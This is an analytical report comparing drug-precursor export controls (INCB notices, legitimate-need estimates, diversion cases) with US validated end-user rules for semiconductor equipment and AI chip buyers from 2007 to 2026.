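INCB's *Precursors* (2025) counts about 34,400 notices from 65 exporting countries and territories in the year to 1 November 2024. UN News gives a similar figure for 2025, over 34,000 planned shipments, with more than 190 countries and territories taking part. Importing governments objected to 8 percent of the notices in the 2024 reporting year, up from 5 percent the year before. Most objections were administrative, and most of the shipments concerned later went ahead, so the rate of attempted diversion that the system catches is far below 8 percent.

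Some objections did expose faulty paperwork. In May 2024 Kenya objected to 500 kg of pseudoephedrine from India because nobody had issued the importer a permit. India also reported stopping two shipments to Yemen, totaling nearly a ton, because the import permits came from the wrong office.

The system works only if governments read the notices. By November 2024, 122 governments had formally asked to receive them, but INCB complains that some registered authorities in Africa do not regularly open theirs.

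A French case from January 2024 shows how a forged permit can succeed even when the importing government replies. France notified Libya of a shipment of 500 kg of ephedrine and 500 kg of pseudoephedrine. Both companies involved appeared to be new to the trade, and other countries had seen earlier suspicious shipments to Libya. The Libyan authorities found that the import permit was forged and objected within the time France had allowed. But the French authorities had already released the goods after receiving an email, supposedly from an official at Libya's health ministry, confirming that the order was legitimate.

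The shipment never reached Libya, and there is no record of it leaving the European Union, where INCB believes the diversion took place. The French authorities had asked the Libyan government through a secure channel, but then acted on an answer that came from outside that channel. Yugoslav officials made much the same mistake when they accepted more papers from the brokers as confirmation of an arms sale.

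### Chemicals that nobody has listed

Traffickers can avoid this paperwork by using a chemical that is not under control. In the year to November 2024, governments reported more than 500 incidents to INCB's alert system, involving 147 different substances. Only 18 of those, about 12 percent, were under international control. These counts don't measure tonnage, and they cover only what officials chose to report. Even so, perfect checks on the 51 listed chemicals would miss most of the substances in these reports.

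Some of the substitutes are what INCB calls designer precursors, which are close chemical relatives of a controlled substance, made to get around the controls. When older ones came under control, traffickers largely switched to new ones. In March 2024 the UN's drugs commission voted to list 16 of these newer chemicals, none with a known legitimate use, along with two fentanyl precursors. The decision took effect almost nine months later, in December. The trade was already large before the vote, with reported seizures for 2023 of almost 56 tons for one family of these chemicals and almost 45 tons for another.

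Controls do help once a chemical is listed. In March 2025 governments used PEN Online to stop three tons of a fentanyl precursor that had come under control only the previous December. UN Ukraine reports that this amount could have yielded between 1.4 and 3.3 tons of fentanyl.

Governments have tried several ways to shorten the delay. Canada and China now control some precursors by chemical group, so a new variant is covered without another vote. INCB runs a voluntary version of its notice system for unlisted chemicals. By November 2024, 15 exporting governments had used it to send almost 1,700 notices, and importing governments had objected to about 13 percent of them.

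China also requires permits for certain destinations. Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026) reports that in September 2026 China raised the number of chemicals needing a permit for export to those three countries from 16 to 18. A separate list of 41 chemicals applies to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan. Exports of the listed chemicals to other countries need no such permit. These rules have the same weakness as the American one in the 1980s, because they depend on the exporter naming the true destination.

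The US rule on AI accelerators already resembles control by group. It covers any data-centre chip above a given total processing performance, so BIS does not have to name each new model. But a manufacturer can design a chip just below the threshold and sell it legally until BIS changes the threshold.

### Comparing an order with what the country needs

The Libyan order would also have failed a much simpler test, because Libya had no legitimate need for either chemical as a raw material.

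Governments send INCB estimates of how much they legitimately need to import each year of four chemicals used to make amphetamine-type drugs. By November 2024, 185 governments had supplied at least one estimate. UNODC's *Legitimate needs for chemicals*, a guidance page from the UN drugs office, tells officials to check these figures before they authorise an export. The calculation is short:

Share of annual need = (amount already notified this year + new order) ÷ annual legitimate need

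Suppose a country reports an annual need of 1,000 kg of ephedrine. Exporters have already notified shipments of 700 kg this year, and a company now orders another 500 kg. The order would bring the total to 1,200 kg, which is 200 kg over the country's own estimate. The exporting authority can then ask the importing government about the excess, which may have a good explanation, such as a new medicine factory. INCB also asks for clarification when planned shipments approach or exceed an estimate.

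If the same country had reported a need of 8,000 kg, those orders would come to only 15 percent of it and nobody would question them. Something close to this happened in Romania, whose estimate for raw ephedrine rose from 1 ton in 2021 to over 8 tons in 2022. INCB thinks the increase may have come from the requirements of a single Romanian company, which would mean the company raised the limit that should have exposed it. The company was supplying a criminal group that made at least 4.7 tons of methamphetamine. After police in four countries broke up the group in 2023, Romania cut its estimate to zero.

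Other estimates are old, and those of more than 45 countries and territories date back over ten years. In its 2017 report, INCB singled out Pakistan, whose unusually high estimated requirements had not changed in recent years. The newspaper Dawn reported that Pakistan's figure for pseudoephedrine was just under 50 tonnes a year, against a global average of 14. The United States adds up its estimated medical, scientific, research and industrial needs, exports and reserve stocks, according to a January 2026 Federal Register notice. An estimate built this way is harder to inflate than the sum of companies' requests, but it may take more work than a small drug authority can do.

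Even an accurate estimate cannot show what a factory does with the chemical. In 2023 Indian authorities examined 3.96 million capsules bound for South Sudan, each supposed to contain 120 mg of pseudoephedrine. The samples they tested contained none. The manufacturer had recorded the full amount, about 475 kg, as used, and its director is accused of diverting it.

### The same test for a data centre

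An exporting state could ask a similar question about an order for AI accelerators: can this buyer actually use so many? The nearest equivalent to a country's annual need is the electricity available at the site. Suppose a data centre has 10 megawatts for its equipment, and each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server, the network and the cooling is included. The second figure is an assumption, and it varies with the design. The site could run:

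10,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 7,100 chips

If the operator already has 5,000 chips and orders 3,000 more, it will own about 900 more than it can power. It may be planning an extension, for which it should have a building permit, or replacing old machines, for which it should have a disposal record. It may also intend the extra chips for somebody else.

The calculation for AI chips has to include every chip the operator already holds. An ephedrine estimate starts again each year because the country has used up last year's supply, but an accelerator bought three years ago may still be running. Because chips last, they are easier to control than chemicals in one respect, since an inspector can count them later and an operator who has sold some cannot claim to have used them up.

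The durability of chips also makes each failure more serious. A stolen drum of precursor makes a limited quantity of drugs, whereas a diverted chip can go on computing for years. Because chips last, their owner can move them after an inspection.

The larger difference is that the number of patients puts some limit on how much cold medicine a country needs, while no comparable figure limits its need for computing. A company with more chips can train a bigger model or serve more customers. Electricity limits what a site can run, but a buyer with enough money can build a larger site. A data centre with ample power and a dangerous customer would easily pass a test based on electricity, so the test is useful mainly against buyers who order chips they lack the power to run. The exporting state should get the power figure from the local grid operator, because relying on the buyer's figure would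 repeat Romania's mistake.

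## How a buyer becomes a validated end-user

Most of the checks described so far apply to one order at a time. Under the US Validated End-User (VEU) program, officials approve the buyer instead. This saves work for everyone involved, but it makes the initial decision much more important.

BIS created the program in June 2007, at first only for China. *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) paired it with a new rule that exporters of about 20 groups of products that had needed no licence for China would need one if they knew the goods were for military use. The United States would be stricter with military buyers and easier on civilian ones, so it needed a way to tell them apart.

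### The application

The buyer can apply, or a supplier can apply on its behalf. The US government can also nominate a company, which is free to decline. The application must contain:

- the company's names and street addresses, including every site where it will use the items
- its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any ties to government or military organisations
- each item it wants to receive, with technical details and the intended use
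- any plan to pass the items on, and to where
- a description of its record-keeping and compliance systems
- a signed letter from someone with authority to bind the company

In the letter, the company promises to use the items only for civil purposes, keep the required records and let US officials carry out on-site reviews.

Approval covers only the listed items that the company's business needs. For example, BIS said it would not let a chemical factory receive chip-making equipment or a computer plant receive aircraft parts. Items controlled for missile-technology or crime-control reasons still need a licence, whoever the buyer is.

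Some exporters doubted that helping a customer through a long application was worthwhile, because BIS would then publish the customer's name where the exporter's competitors could see it. BIS replied that many buyers in China already had several American suppliers, all of whom would benefit.

### Four reviews and a unanimous vote

GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, describes Commerce's internal review. It has four parts:

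1. Compliance: staff confirm who owns the company, go through its licensing history and assess its compliance plan.
2. Enforcement: they compare the application with the company's enforcement record and look for adverse information.
3. Item and end use: they judge whether the items fit the stated use and the company's business.
4. Intelligence: the intelligence agencies vet the parties to the application.

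Mario Mancuso, the under secretary who ran BIS, said in a February 2008 speech published by BIS (2008) that staff looked at past transactions for evidence that the applicant had not diverted US technology to others, "including its own corporate affiliates". He said engineers also considered which uses of each item were plausible, given what officials knew about the applicant.

The application then goes to the End-User Review Committee, which has 30 days to decide, not counting time spent waiting for further information. The committee must vote unanimously to admit a company or add an item to its list, but a simple majority can remove either. The stricter rule for additions is sensible because the status replaces later licence reviews. An agency that disagrees with a decision can take it to a higher committee, which decides by majority, so one department's objection is not necessarily final.

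The committee can also ask to visit the applicant before it votes. It visited none of the first five companies, which BIS approved in October 2007. Commerce officials told GAO that the members already knew these companies from their long licensing history.

Three of the five could receive chip-making equipment or materials: Applied Materials China, Shanghai Hua Hong NEC and SMIC, a chipmaker that BIS put on the Entity List in 2020. The other two were BHA Aerocomposite Parts, which makes aircraft parts, and National Semiconductor. The five companies together accounted for 18 percent of the value of licensed US exports to China in 2006.

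### What replaces the check on each shipment

Each approved company receives an advisory opinion, a confidential letter that sets out its particular conditions. For example, the company may have to screen its own customers or make only certain kinds of chips with the equipment. The company may use the items only at its own sites or at sites it effectively controls, and it needs BIS's permission to pass them on.

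Exporters must report each calendar year's VEU shipments by 15 February of the following year. BIS might therefore receive the report on a January shipment more than 13 months after the goods left. Exporters must also file shipping documents with the government for every VEU export, so BIS does not have to rely on the annual report alone.

Commerce told GAO that it was conducting or planning three layers of review. Every six months it would examine each company using public data, the company's own reports, intelligence and enforcement records. A second review, beginning six months after the first VEU shipment, would add export data from the Census Bureau and the American suppliers. The committee could then order an on-site review if the results warranted one. Most of this work consists of checking records in Washington, so an official might never see the equipment.

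GAO compared VEU status with the two existing kinds of licence. One of these, the special comprehensive licence, already let an exporter make repeated shipments without getting each one approved.

| | Individual licence | Special comprehensive licence | VEU status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The exporter | The exporter | The buyer |
| How long it lasts | Usually two years | Four years, with a possible extension of four more | Until BIS revokes it |
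| Internal controls | No formal program required | Formal programs for exporter and recipient | The applicant must describe its system |
| Visits in China | End-use visits under a 2004 understanding | End-use visits under the 2004 understanding | On-site reviews, with terms still unsettled in September 2008 |

Validated end-user status has no end date, which is a weakness. A licence-holder has to return to the government every few years and answer questions again, while a validated end-user keeps its status until officials withdraw it, as they did for several chip plants in 2025.

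### The 2008 audit

GAO's first finding was that companies hardly used the program. By June 2008, only one of the three companies eligible for chip-making equipment and materials had received any under its new status. About 6 percent of US exports of chip-making equipment to China since October 2007 had gone through the program, and the rest had gone under licences. Commerce had also issued three licences for items that exporters could have shipped without one.

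The companies gave different reasons. One was upgrading its administrative systems and planned to switch to the program that autumn. Another blamed a global slowdown in its industry. A third said some of its suppliers preferred their existing licences because Commerce had asked validated companies to obtain an extra document from the Chinese government.

China required an End-User Statement from its commerce ministry before it would allow a US end-use check. But the 2007 rule required the statement only where an exporter needed a licence. By exempting validated end-users from licensing, BIS had also exempted them from the document its inspectors needed for access. In April 2008 the US Commerce Department asked the five companies to obtain the statements voluntarily, which brought back some of the paperwork the program was supposed to remove.

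Some companies that commented on the draft rule warned BIS that the Chinese ministry would refuse checks on validated end-users. BIS answered that it would explain the program to the Chinese government and encourage cooperation, then started the program without an agreement. In October 2007 the ministry barred companies in China from hosting foreign officials for export-control investigations without its permission. It also asked Commerce to approve no more companies until the two sides had agreed on terms for on-site reviews. *Some China Firms Avoid US Technology*, a New York Times article from January 2008, reported that as many as a dozen more companies were awaiting approval.

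Commerce asked to carry out one on-site review under a 2004 understanding on end-use visits, but the two governments postponed it while they negotiated. Commerce also had no settled procedure for these reviews, and the US export control officer in Beijing told the auditors that she knew of none. In April 2008, ten months after the program began, Commerce circulated draft criteria for choosing which companies to visit, but the agencies had still not agreed on them in September.

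The older licensing system also had problems. In fiscal years 2002 to 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licences for chip-making equipment and materials bound for China. About 62 percent of them (903) carried a condition requiring Commerce to check the goods after delivery. Commerce would not let GAO publish how many checks officials actually made, arguing that this would help violators. GAO could say only that checks on this equipment remained limited.

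The program was also meant to improve security by freeing officials to look harder at less familiar buyers. The head of Commerce's technology evaluation office doubted this. He said licence applications were rising every year, so any time saved might only let the department keep oversight at its current level.

### Commerce's answer and the agreement of 2009

GAO recommended suspending the program until the United States had an agreement with China on reviews and a general procedure for conducting them. Commerce disagreed, saying that it could inspect validated companies under the 2004 understanding, that general procedures for end-use checks already existed, and that each on-site review needed its own guidance. It also objected to the word "trusted", which it thought made the screening sound lax. GAO pointed out that Commerce officials had used the word themselves, including in testimony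 to Congress.

Commerce was partly right about access, because the 2004 understanding gave it some way to inspect. But in its own 2007 rule, Commerce had called VEU reviews "separate and distinct" from visits under that understanding, and it admitted that the paperwork involved was cumbersome. GAO also argued that an ordinary end-use check is too narrow a model for an on-site review. The check confirms that an item is being used as the licence states, while the review is supposed to examine the company's compliance more broadly.

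Three months later, Commerce was considering what GAO had recommended. The Washington Times (2008) reported on 17 December that the department had drafted a rule to suspend the program. An official told the newspaper that the government would fix or end it before President Bush left office on 20 January. In the *Statement of Under Secretary of Commerce Mario Mancuso* (Department of Commerce, 2008), issued the same day, Mancuso said officials had recently conducted checks in China under the existing framework. He denied that the missing procedures posed a security risk but confirmed that suspension was an option.

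In January 2009, the two governments agreed to on-site reviews. The prospect of suspension may have helped, since companies in China stood to lose easier access to American equipment. Commerce told GAO that it had begun the reviews, and GAO closed its recommendations as implemented. The agreement is classified, and GAO's public entry doesn't include the number of reviews or their results, so outsiders can't tell how much access the United States gained.

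### The dispute over Hua Hong NEC and BHA

A second critic thought that Commerce had admitted the wrong companies, an objection that better inspections would not answer. The Wisconsin Project, a research group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, argued in its 2008 report *In China We Trust?* that two of the first five companies should have failed the vetting because of their owners.

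Hua Hong NEC made chips in Shanghai. Its controlling shareholder, the Huahong Group, was majority-owned by China Electronics Corporation (CEC), a state conglomerate that made military and consumer electronics. The US Justice Department had described one CEC subsidiary as a "technology procurement arm of the People's Liberation Army". The State Department had sanctioned another, CEIEC, in December 2006 under a law against weapons proliferation to Iran and Syria. The Wisconsin Project feared that CEC could obtain equipment through Hua Hong NEC, its approved subsidiary, and move it to another subsidiary.

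BHA was a joint venture between two American companies, Boeing and Hexcel, and AVIC I, a Chinese state company that built fighters and bombers. The American owners had poor export records too. Boeing had agreed to pay $15 million over allegations that it exported navigation sensors to China without authorisation, despite repeated State Department warnings. Hexcel had paid $203,400 to settle 22 charges, three of them for illegal exports of carbon fabric to China. Hexcel could now send the same product to BHA without a licence and, as in the SIG Sauer case, the seller had a stake in the buyer.

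According to The Washington Times, Mancuso called the argument a "leap of logic" and described the companies' ties to the sanctioned firms as "very, very attenuated". He said that officials had considered corporate affiliations, using both classified and public information, and that the agencies had approved all five companies unanimously. He also said that nobody could trade in China without dealing with some affiliate of the government. Commerce argued in its reply to GAO that none of the five was a "Chinese company", because two were subsidiaries of American firms, two were joint ventures and one had shares listed in New York and Hong Kong.

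"Attenuated" poorly describes Hua Hong NEC, because CEC owned a majority of its parent. It fits BHA somewhat better, since AVIC I shared ownership with two American companies. But the Wisconsin Project did not show that Hua Hong NEC or BHA had diverted anything. Its evidence concerned the conduct of their owners and sister companies, while Commerce relied mainly on the two companies' own conduct.

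The rule did not specify whether the applicant's own conduct or its parent's should count for more. The committee had to consider the applicant's record of "exclusive engagement in civil end-use activities", and a civilian chip factory could pass that test even if its parent also made radar for the army. The 2023 licence requirement for AI chips depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. This test is easy to apply and leaves less room for argument, but it does not distinguish harmless subsidiaries from dangerous ones.

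Deciding which owners count as military is also hard. The Wisconsin Project's *Sweeping US Lists Seek to Restrict Trade Investment That Support Chinese Military* (2021) compared the US government's lists of companies linked to China's armed forces. The lists used similar criteria and named 86 entities in all, but only 20 appeared on every list.

### The warehouse in Beijing

In April 2009 Commerce approved another company, Aviza Technology China, to receive items at five locations, including a bonded warehouse in Beijing. The Wisconsin Project's *Newest Designation Reinforces Concerns About Validated End-User Program* found that the warehouse had the same street address as CEIEC, the CEC subsidiary that had been under sanctions until December 2008, and CEIEC's defence electronics department.

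The warehouse belonged to CIES, once a wholly owned subsidiary of CEIEC. CIES said it had restructured in 2005, now belonged to nine private shareholders and had no relationship with its former parent. But at least 70 shipments reached the United States in 2008 under CIES's old name, which included "CEIEC", and more followed in 2009.

The shipping records are only modest evidence of a continuing link, since a company may keep using an old name out of habit. The shared address is more worrying, because goods in a warehouse are at risk from anyone who can get into it, whoever owns the company. It should also have been easy to notice, since the application requires a street address for every site and a search for other companies at each address would probably have turned up CEIEC. A visit before approval might have shown how well the warehouse was separated from its neighbours.

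### What a clean licensing record can predict

The VEU program is based on the assumption that a company that behaved well when officials reviewed each shipment will continue to do so after those reviews stop. Commerce repeatedly cited the companies' licensing history, and the committee considered that history good enough to make visits unnecessary.

A company's import record is some evidence that it will comply. A company with years of licensed imports has probably learned the rules, hired people to follow them and built systems to track its equipment. It also has more to lose, since revocation would end its easy access to American suppliers. Mancuso hoped that competitors would improve their own compliance to win the same advantage. Commerce also used intelligence reports and technical analysis alongside the record.

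But a clean record may only mean that nobody checked. Figures from a later period suggest that checks were rare. VOA (2023) cites a congressional report that US officers in China made an average of 55 end-user checks a year between 2016 and 2021, against roughly 4,000 active licences. If each check covered a different licence, officers checked about 1.4 percent of licences a year.

Suppose that a company diverts goods under two of its licences, that both stay active for five years, and that officials choose which licences to check at random. The two licences give officials ten chances to find the problem, one per licence per year. The probability that they miss every time is:

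(1 − 55 ÷ 4,000)¹⁰ ≈ 0.87

Even if every check exposed the diversion, the company would have an 87 percent chance of keeping a clean record. The real chance is probably lower, because officials focus their checks on sensitive goods and suspicious buyers. Still, a clean record is much stronger evidence if it comes with a list of visits, and Commerce did not publish one.

Licensing also affects how companies behave. An applicant knows that officials will examine its next order, and a company hoping for VEU status has an extra reason to be careful until it is approved. Its good conduct under licences may be partly a result of the licences, in which case its record is a weaker guide to how it will behave without them.

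An earlier diversion, described by the Wisconsin Project, shows how licence conditions can expose a breach. In the 1990s the American aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas sold machine tools to China, and several ended up far from the approved destination, at an AVIC factory that made fighter planes and cruise missiles. Officials discovered this because of conditions attached to the export licence. The old system did not prevent the diversion, but under it officials knew which machines to look for and where. Under the VEU program, they would depend more on the company's records or on a discretionary visit.

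Neither GAO nor the Wisconsin Project reported a diversion by any of the first five companies under their new status, but the program's first year provided too little evidence to settle the question. Only 6 percent of the chip-equipment trade had gone through the program, and Commerce had not yet completed a VEU-specific review. Commerce could have tested its assumption with little effort by admitting each company for a trial year and counting the equipment at the start and end. Passing would have shown how a company behaved without licences, which its earlier record could not show.

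### India, and China's plan for rare earths

BIS's later notice *Validated End User* records that India became the second eligible country on 1 October 2007, before BIS had approved any company in China. The admission procedure is the same for both countries, but each approval covers only one, so a company with factories in both would need a separate authorisation for each. Because the committee also weighs the host country's own export controls, it can treat similar companies in India and China differently.

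China may now be adopting its own "validated end-user" system. *China to keep U.S. military from getting its rare-earth magnets* (Emont and Huang, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes the plan, citing people familiar with it. The system would speed up exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, while excluding companies with ties to the US military. Approved companies would not need a licence for each shipment, according to investingLive's summary of the report, *China to restrict US military access with new rare earth export system* (2025).

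The reports describe a plan, and later events do not show that China has carried it out. Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a commerce ministry spokesperson was still speaking of the "review and approval" of rare-earth licences for Europe. This suggests that ordinary licensing continues, though it does not rule out faster treatment for some buyers.

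China has been more open about the buyers it rejects. It kept its ban on dual-use exports to US military users when it relaxed other controls in November 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury's note *China Suspends Export Controls Certain Critical Minerals Related Items*. In June 2026 it placed export controls on ten named American entities, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, as Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* reports. A blacklist takes much less work than a list of trusted buyers, because officials only need a reason to distrust the companies they name.

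If China builds a trusted list, its officials will face the same problem Commerce faced with BHA. Boeing makes airliners and also supplies the US military, so a Chinese official would have to decide whether a civilian factory that Boeing partly owns counts as a military buyer.

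## US rules for certifying buyers of AI chips, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 the United States opened validated end-user status to data centres, and BIS again had to set criteria for trusting a buyer. It changed them several times over the next two years. Under President Biden, officials planned to examine how an operator secured its buildings and networks and whom it served. The Trump administration shelved that plan and relied more on individual licences, deals with governments and the location of a company's headquarters.

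| Route | What someone must show | Who decides | What the buyer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center VEU (October 2024) | Site and network security, customers, ties to blacklisted parties, support from the host government | End-User Review Committee | Equipment for approved data centres without a licence for each shipment |
| Universal VEU (January 2025, never enforced) | Ownership of the computing capacity and compliance with set guidelines | BIS, after a detailed application | One approval for data centres in most of the world |
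| National VEU (January 2025, never enforced) | The same ownership, plus any dealings with governments or armed forces in embargoed countries | Several departments together | Approval for listed data centres, up to a limit |
| Licences for China (January 2026) | Test results for the chip and the exporter's certifications about the buyer | BIS, case by case | A chance of a licence |
| UAE list (July 2026) | Ability to comply and a good record | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting two other officials | AI chips without a licence |
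| Exemption for US companies (November 2026) | A headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States | Nobody in advance, but the exporter must report | AI chips without a licence in five countries |

### The Data Center VEU

By 2024, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI accelerators to any country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. Groups D:1 and D:4 list countries that raise national-security or missile-technology concerns, and included the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where companies wanted to build large data centres.

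BIS was willing to let chips into some of these countries, though not into those in D:5, such as China. According to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), BIS thought AI could improve health care and education abroad, so it would let the chips go to operators that could keep them secure. Its press release, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), adds that BIS also wanted to reduce paperwork for exporters.

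A data-centre operator had to submit everything that a factory in China did, and also:

- a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law or some other exceptional circumstance prevented this
- an overview of its dealings with organisations on US export-control and sanctions lists
- a description of the security at every site that would hold the chips, and of its rules on which employees could enter the building or log in
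- an information security plan, covering monitoring, staff, the identity of cloud customers and the reporting of incidents
- its network design, service providers and plan for keeping banned suppliers out
- an account of how much computing power each intended use would need

The last of these resembles the estimates of legitimate need that governments send to INCB for drug precursors. Officials could compare it with the number of chips ordered. But the applicant supplied the figure, and Romania's ephedrine estimate suggests that such figures can be raised to match the order.

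According to the Federal Register notice, an interested company's government would also have to approach the Commerce and State Departments, and officials would consider whether the host country had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the chips. BIS's regulation, *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, did not mention these assurances, and the press release said only that approval might include them. Applicants therefore could not be sure whether the assurances were compulsory.

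The End-User Review Committee decided each application, using the same procedure as for the factories. If it approved, BIS sent the operator a letter with conditions suited to the risk. BIS's examples included keeping out anyone who worked for a party on the Entity List, admitting US inspectors, and not supplying computing power above a set threshold to countries of concern.

The operator could then receive any controlled item that a data centre needs, except military items and the goods that the original program also excluded. It could use the equipment only at its own approved sites, and could move it within the country only between those sites. Sending it abroad required separate permission from BIS.

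Operators also had to report more often than the exporters who supplied the Chinese factories. By 15 January and 15 July each year, they had to send BIS an inventory of the chips, their arrival dates, an account of how they used the computing power, and a list of customers that described how each one used it. If a chip arrived on 1 January, BIS would learn about it six and a half months later, about half the longest delay under the original program.

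US officials could check the inventory by visiting and counting. The customer list would be harder to verify, because the operator writes it and may not know who is behind an account.

### Did BIS ever admit a data centre?

BIS does not appear to have approved any data centre as a validated end-user (VEU). An approval would be public, because BIS has to add the name and location of each approved data centre to its VEU list. The list published with the October 2024 rule contained only holders of the original status, now called General VEU, such as Applied Materials and a Boeing factory in Tianjin. BIS does not appear to have announced a data-centre approval since.

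BIS had expected only ten applications, and operators had little time to apply before the AI Diffusion Rule changed the program in January 2025, three and a half months after it opened. In that time, an operator would have had to document its security, disclose its customers and persuade its government to negotiate with two US departments. The Data Center VEU was the most demanding scheme the United States had designed for AI chips, but it had no participants, so there is no evidence of how well its conditions would have worked or how many operators would have accepted them.

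### Universal and national status

The AI Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, which would have made trusted status valuable to many more buyers. The rule created two versions of that status for data centres.

Universal VEU status was meant for companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 close allies. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025), a notice to exporters, explains that a single approval would have let the holder build data centres anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries. The company had to own its computing capacity, certify that it would follow guidelines attached to the rule, and go through what the notice calls an "intensive application process". It also had to stay within limits on how much of its computing power it placed in each region.

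Companies headquartered or located outside Macau and the D:5 countries could apply for National VEU status. They too had to own their computing capacity, and they had to disclose their dealings with government and military organisations in Macau and the D:5 countries, including direct sales and contracts. Several departments would review each application. BIS would then have listed the company by name and capped the total processing performance it could receive.

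The ownership requirement matters because one company may own the chips in a data centre while another owns the building and a third runs the machines. If the owner could not vouch for everything in the application, it had to name the other companies involved. Otherwise BIS might have approved an owner that had excellent policies but did not control who could enter the server room.

The terms for national status were looser in one respect, because the company could choose whether the public list showed the data centre's location or just a corporate address. Omitting the location might help protect the site, but it would also make outside scrutiny harder. The Wisconsin Project could raise its concerns about the Beijing warehouse only because BIS had published the address.

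### A rule on paper for 18 months

Industry and allied governments protested the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. NVIDIA called it misguided, and the European Commission objected that it restricted some EU member states but not others.

On 13 May 2025, days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce it. The administration said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements (quoted in Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, 2026). BIS promised to rescind the rule formally and replace it.

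Neither happened for 18 months. The regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement, but BIS enforced it only for exports to D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries and for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. Exporters had to check separate announcements to learn which parts of the regulations BIS was not enforcing. The rollback also created doubt about the older requirement covering Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. BIS settled the matter with guidance in May 2026, according to Wise's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*.

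BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule removes the worldwide licence requirement and the AI Diffusion Rule's other changes to the regulations. Morrison Foerster point out that BIS kept a few parts, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on chips made abroad with US technology.

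The AI Diffusion Rule created universal and national validated end-user (VEU) status, so its rescission should end both. General VEU and the Data Center VEU predate the rule and should survive, under terms close to those of October 2024. General VEU covers less than it did, because BIS decided in August 2025 to remove the Chinese operations of Intel, Samsung and SK hynix (*Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*).

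The Data Center VEU could now be useful to more companies. Under its 2024 terms, it is available wherever BIS requires a licence for AI chips, except in D:5 countries. The November 2026 rule extended the licence requirement to five more countries, so an operator in Malaysia or Brazil would have a reason to apply.

### Licences and agreements for Gulf buyers

While the general rules were unsettled, buyers in the Gulf obtained chips through licences and agreements between governments, an approach that began under President Biden. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and said the two companies had given security assurances to the US and UAE governments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. Its announcement did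 not specify those requirements.

In July 2026 BIS went further and let some buyers in the UAE receive AI chips without a licence. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country out of the missile-technology group and into A:5, a group made up largely of NATO members and other US allies. The move did not free AI chips by itself, as Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* stresses. An exporter still needs a licence unless the recipient and every end-user are on a new list, BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740*, which contains:

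- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its affiliate Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

Other companies can ask to join. BIS considers US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply and its track record. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which can each block a VEU application in committee, have no stated role. The published procedure also doesn't require the customer lists and security plans that Data Center VEU applicants had to provide, though officials could presumably request them.

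The approvals of G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. According to the Federal Register notice, both must become US companies by then or apply again to stay on the list. BIS did not explain what becoming a US company would involve. Reincorporating in the US would give American courts firmer jurisdiction over them, but it would not necessarily change who runs or uses the data centres.

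The list attaches no security, reporting or inspection conditions to the chips that G42 and Core42 receive. The companies' earlier licences, or the agreement between the two governments, may contain such conditions, but outsiders cannot check this. The column for the companies' addresses contains only the word "reserved".

BIS justified the change mainly by citing the UAE's alliance with the United States. The UAE had worked with the United States against Iran, most recently during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, and had invested over $1 trillion in the US economy. Only two of BIS's reasons bear directly on whether the chips might be diverted. It said that the UAE had become a regional leader in export controls and that a US export control officer was stationed there.

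The UAE is the only country in the new US group outside the multilateral export control regimes, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, according to a Reuters report in Gulf Times, *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). Under the VEU rules, the End-User Review Committee must consider whether a host country supports and adheres to those regimes. A data-centre operator in the UAE might therefore have found it harder to qualify in 2024 than to join the list in 2026.

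In the notice's most contentious sentence, BIS said it intended to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an investment firm backed by the UAE state, for chips and servers bound for the UAE. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a cryptocurrency issued by a company affiliated with President Trump's family to make a $2 billion investment. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule. BIS gave no reason for singling out MGX, which makes it harder to dismiss the suspicion that the business connection influenced the agency, although the timing does not show that it did.

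Saudi Arabia did not get a similar list, so Humain still needed licences.

### H200-class chips for China

In January 2026 BIS began considering applications to export some AI chips to China on their merits, instead of presuming it would refuse them. To qualify, a chip had to fall within limits on processing performance and memory speed, and to have been on sale in the United States by 13 January. BIS named two products that fit the limits, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

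An outside laboratory must test a representative sample of the chips to confirm that they are what the exporter says they are, and certify the results to BIS. The lab must be headquartered in the United States, be free of Chinese control, and have the necessary expertise and no financial ties to anyone involved in the sale.

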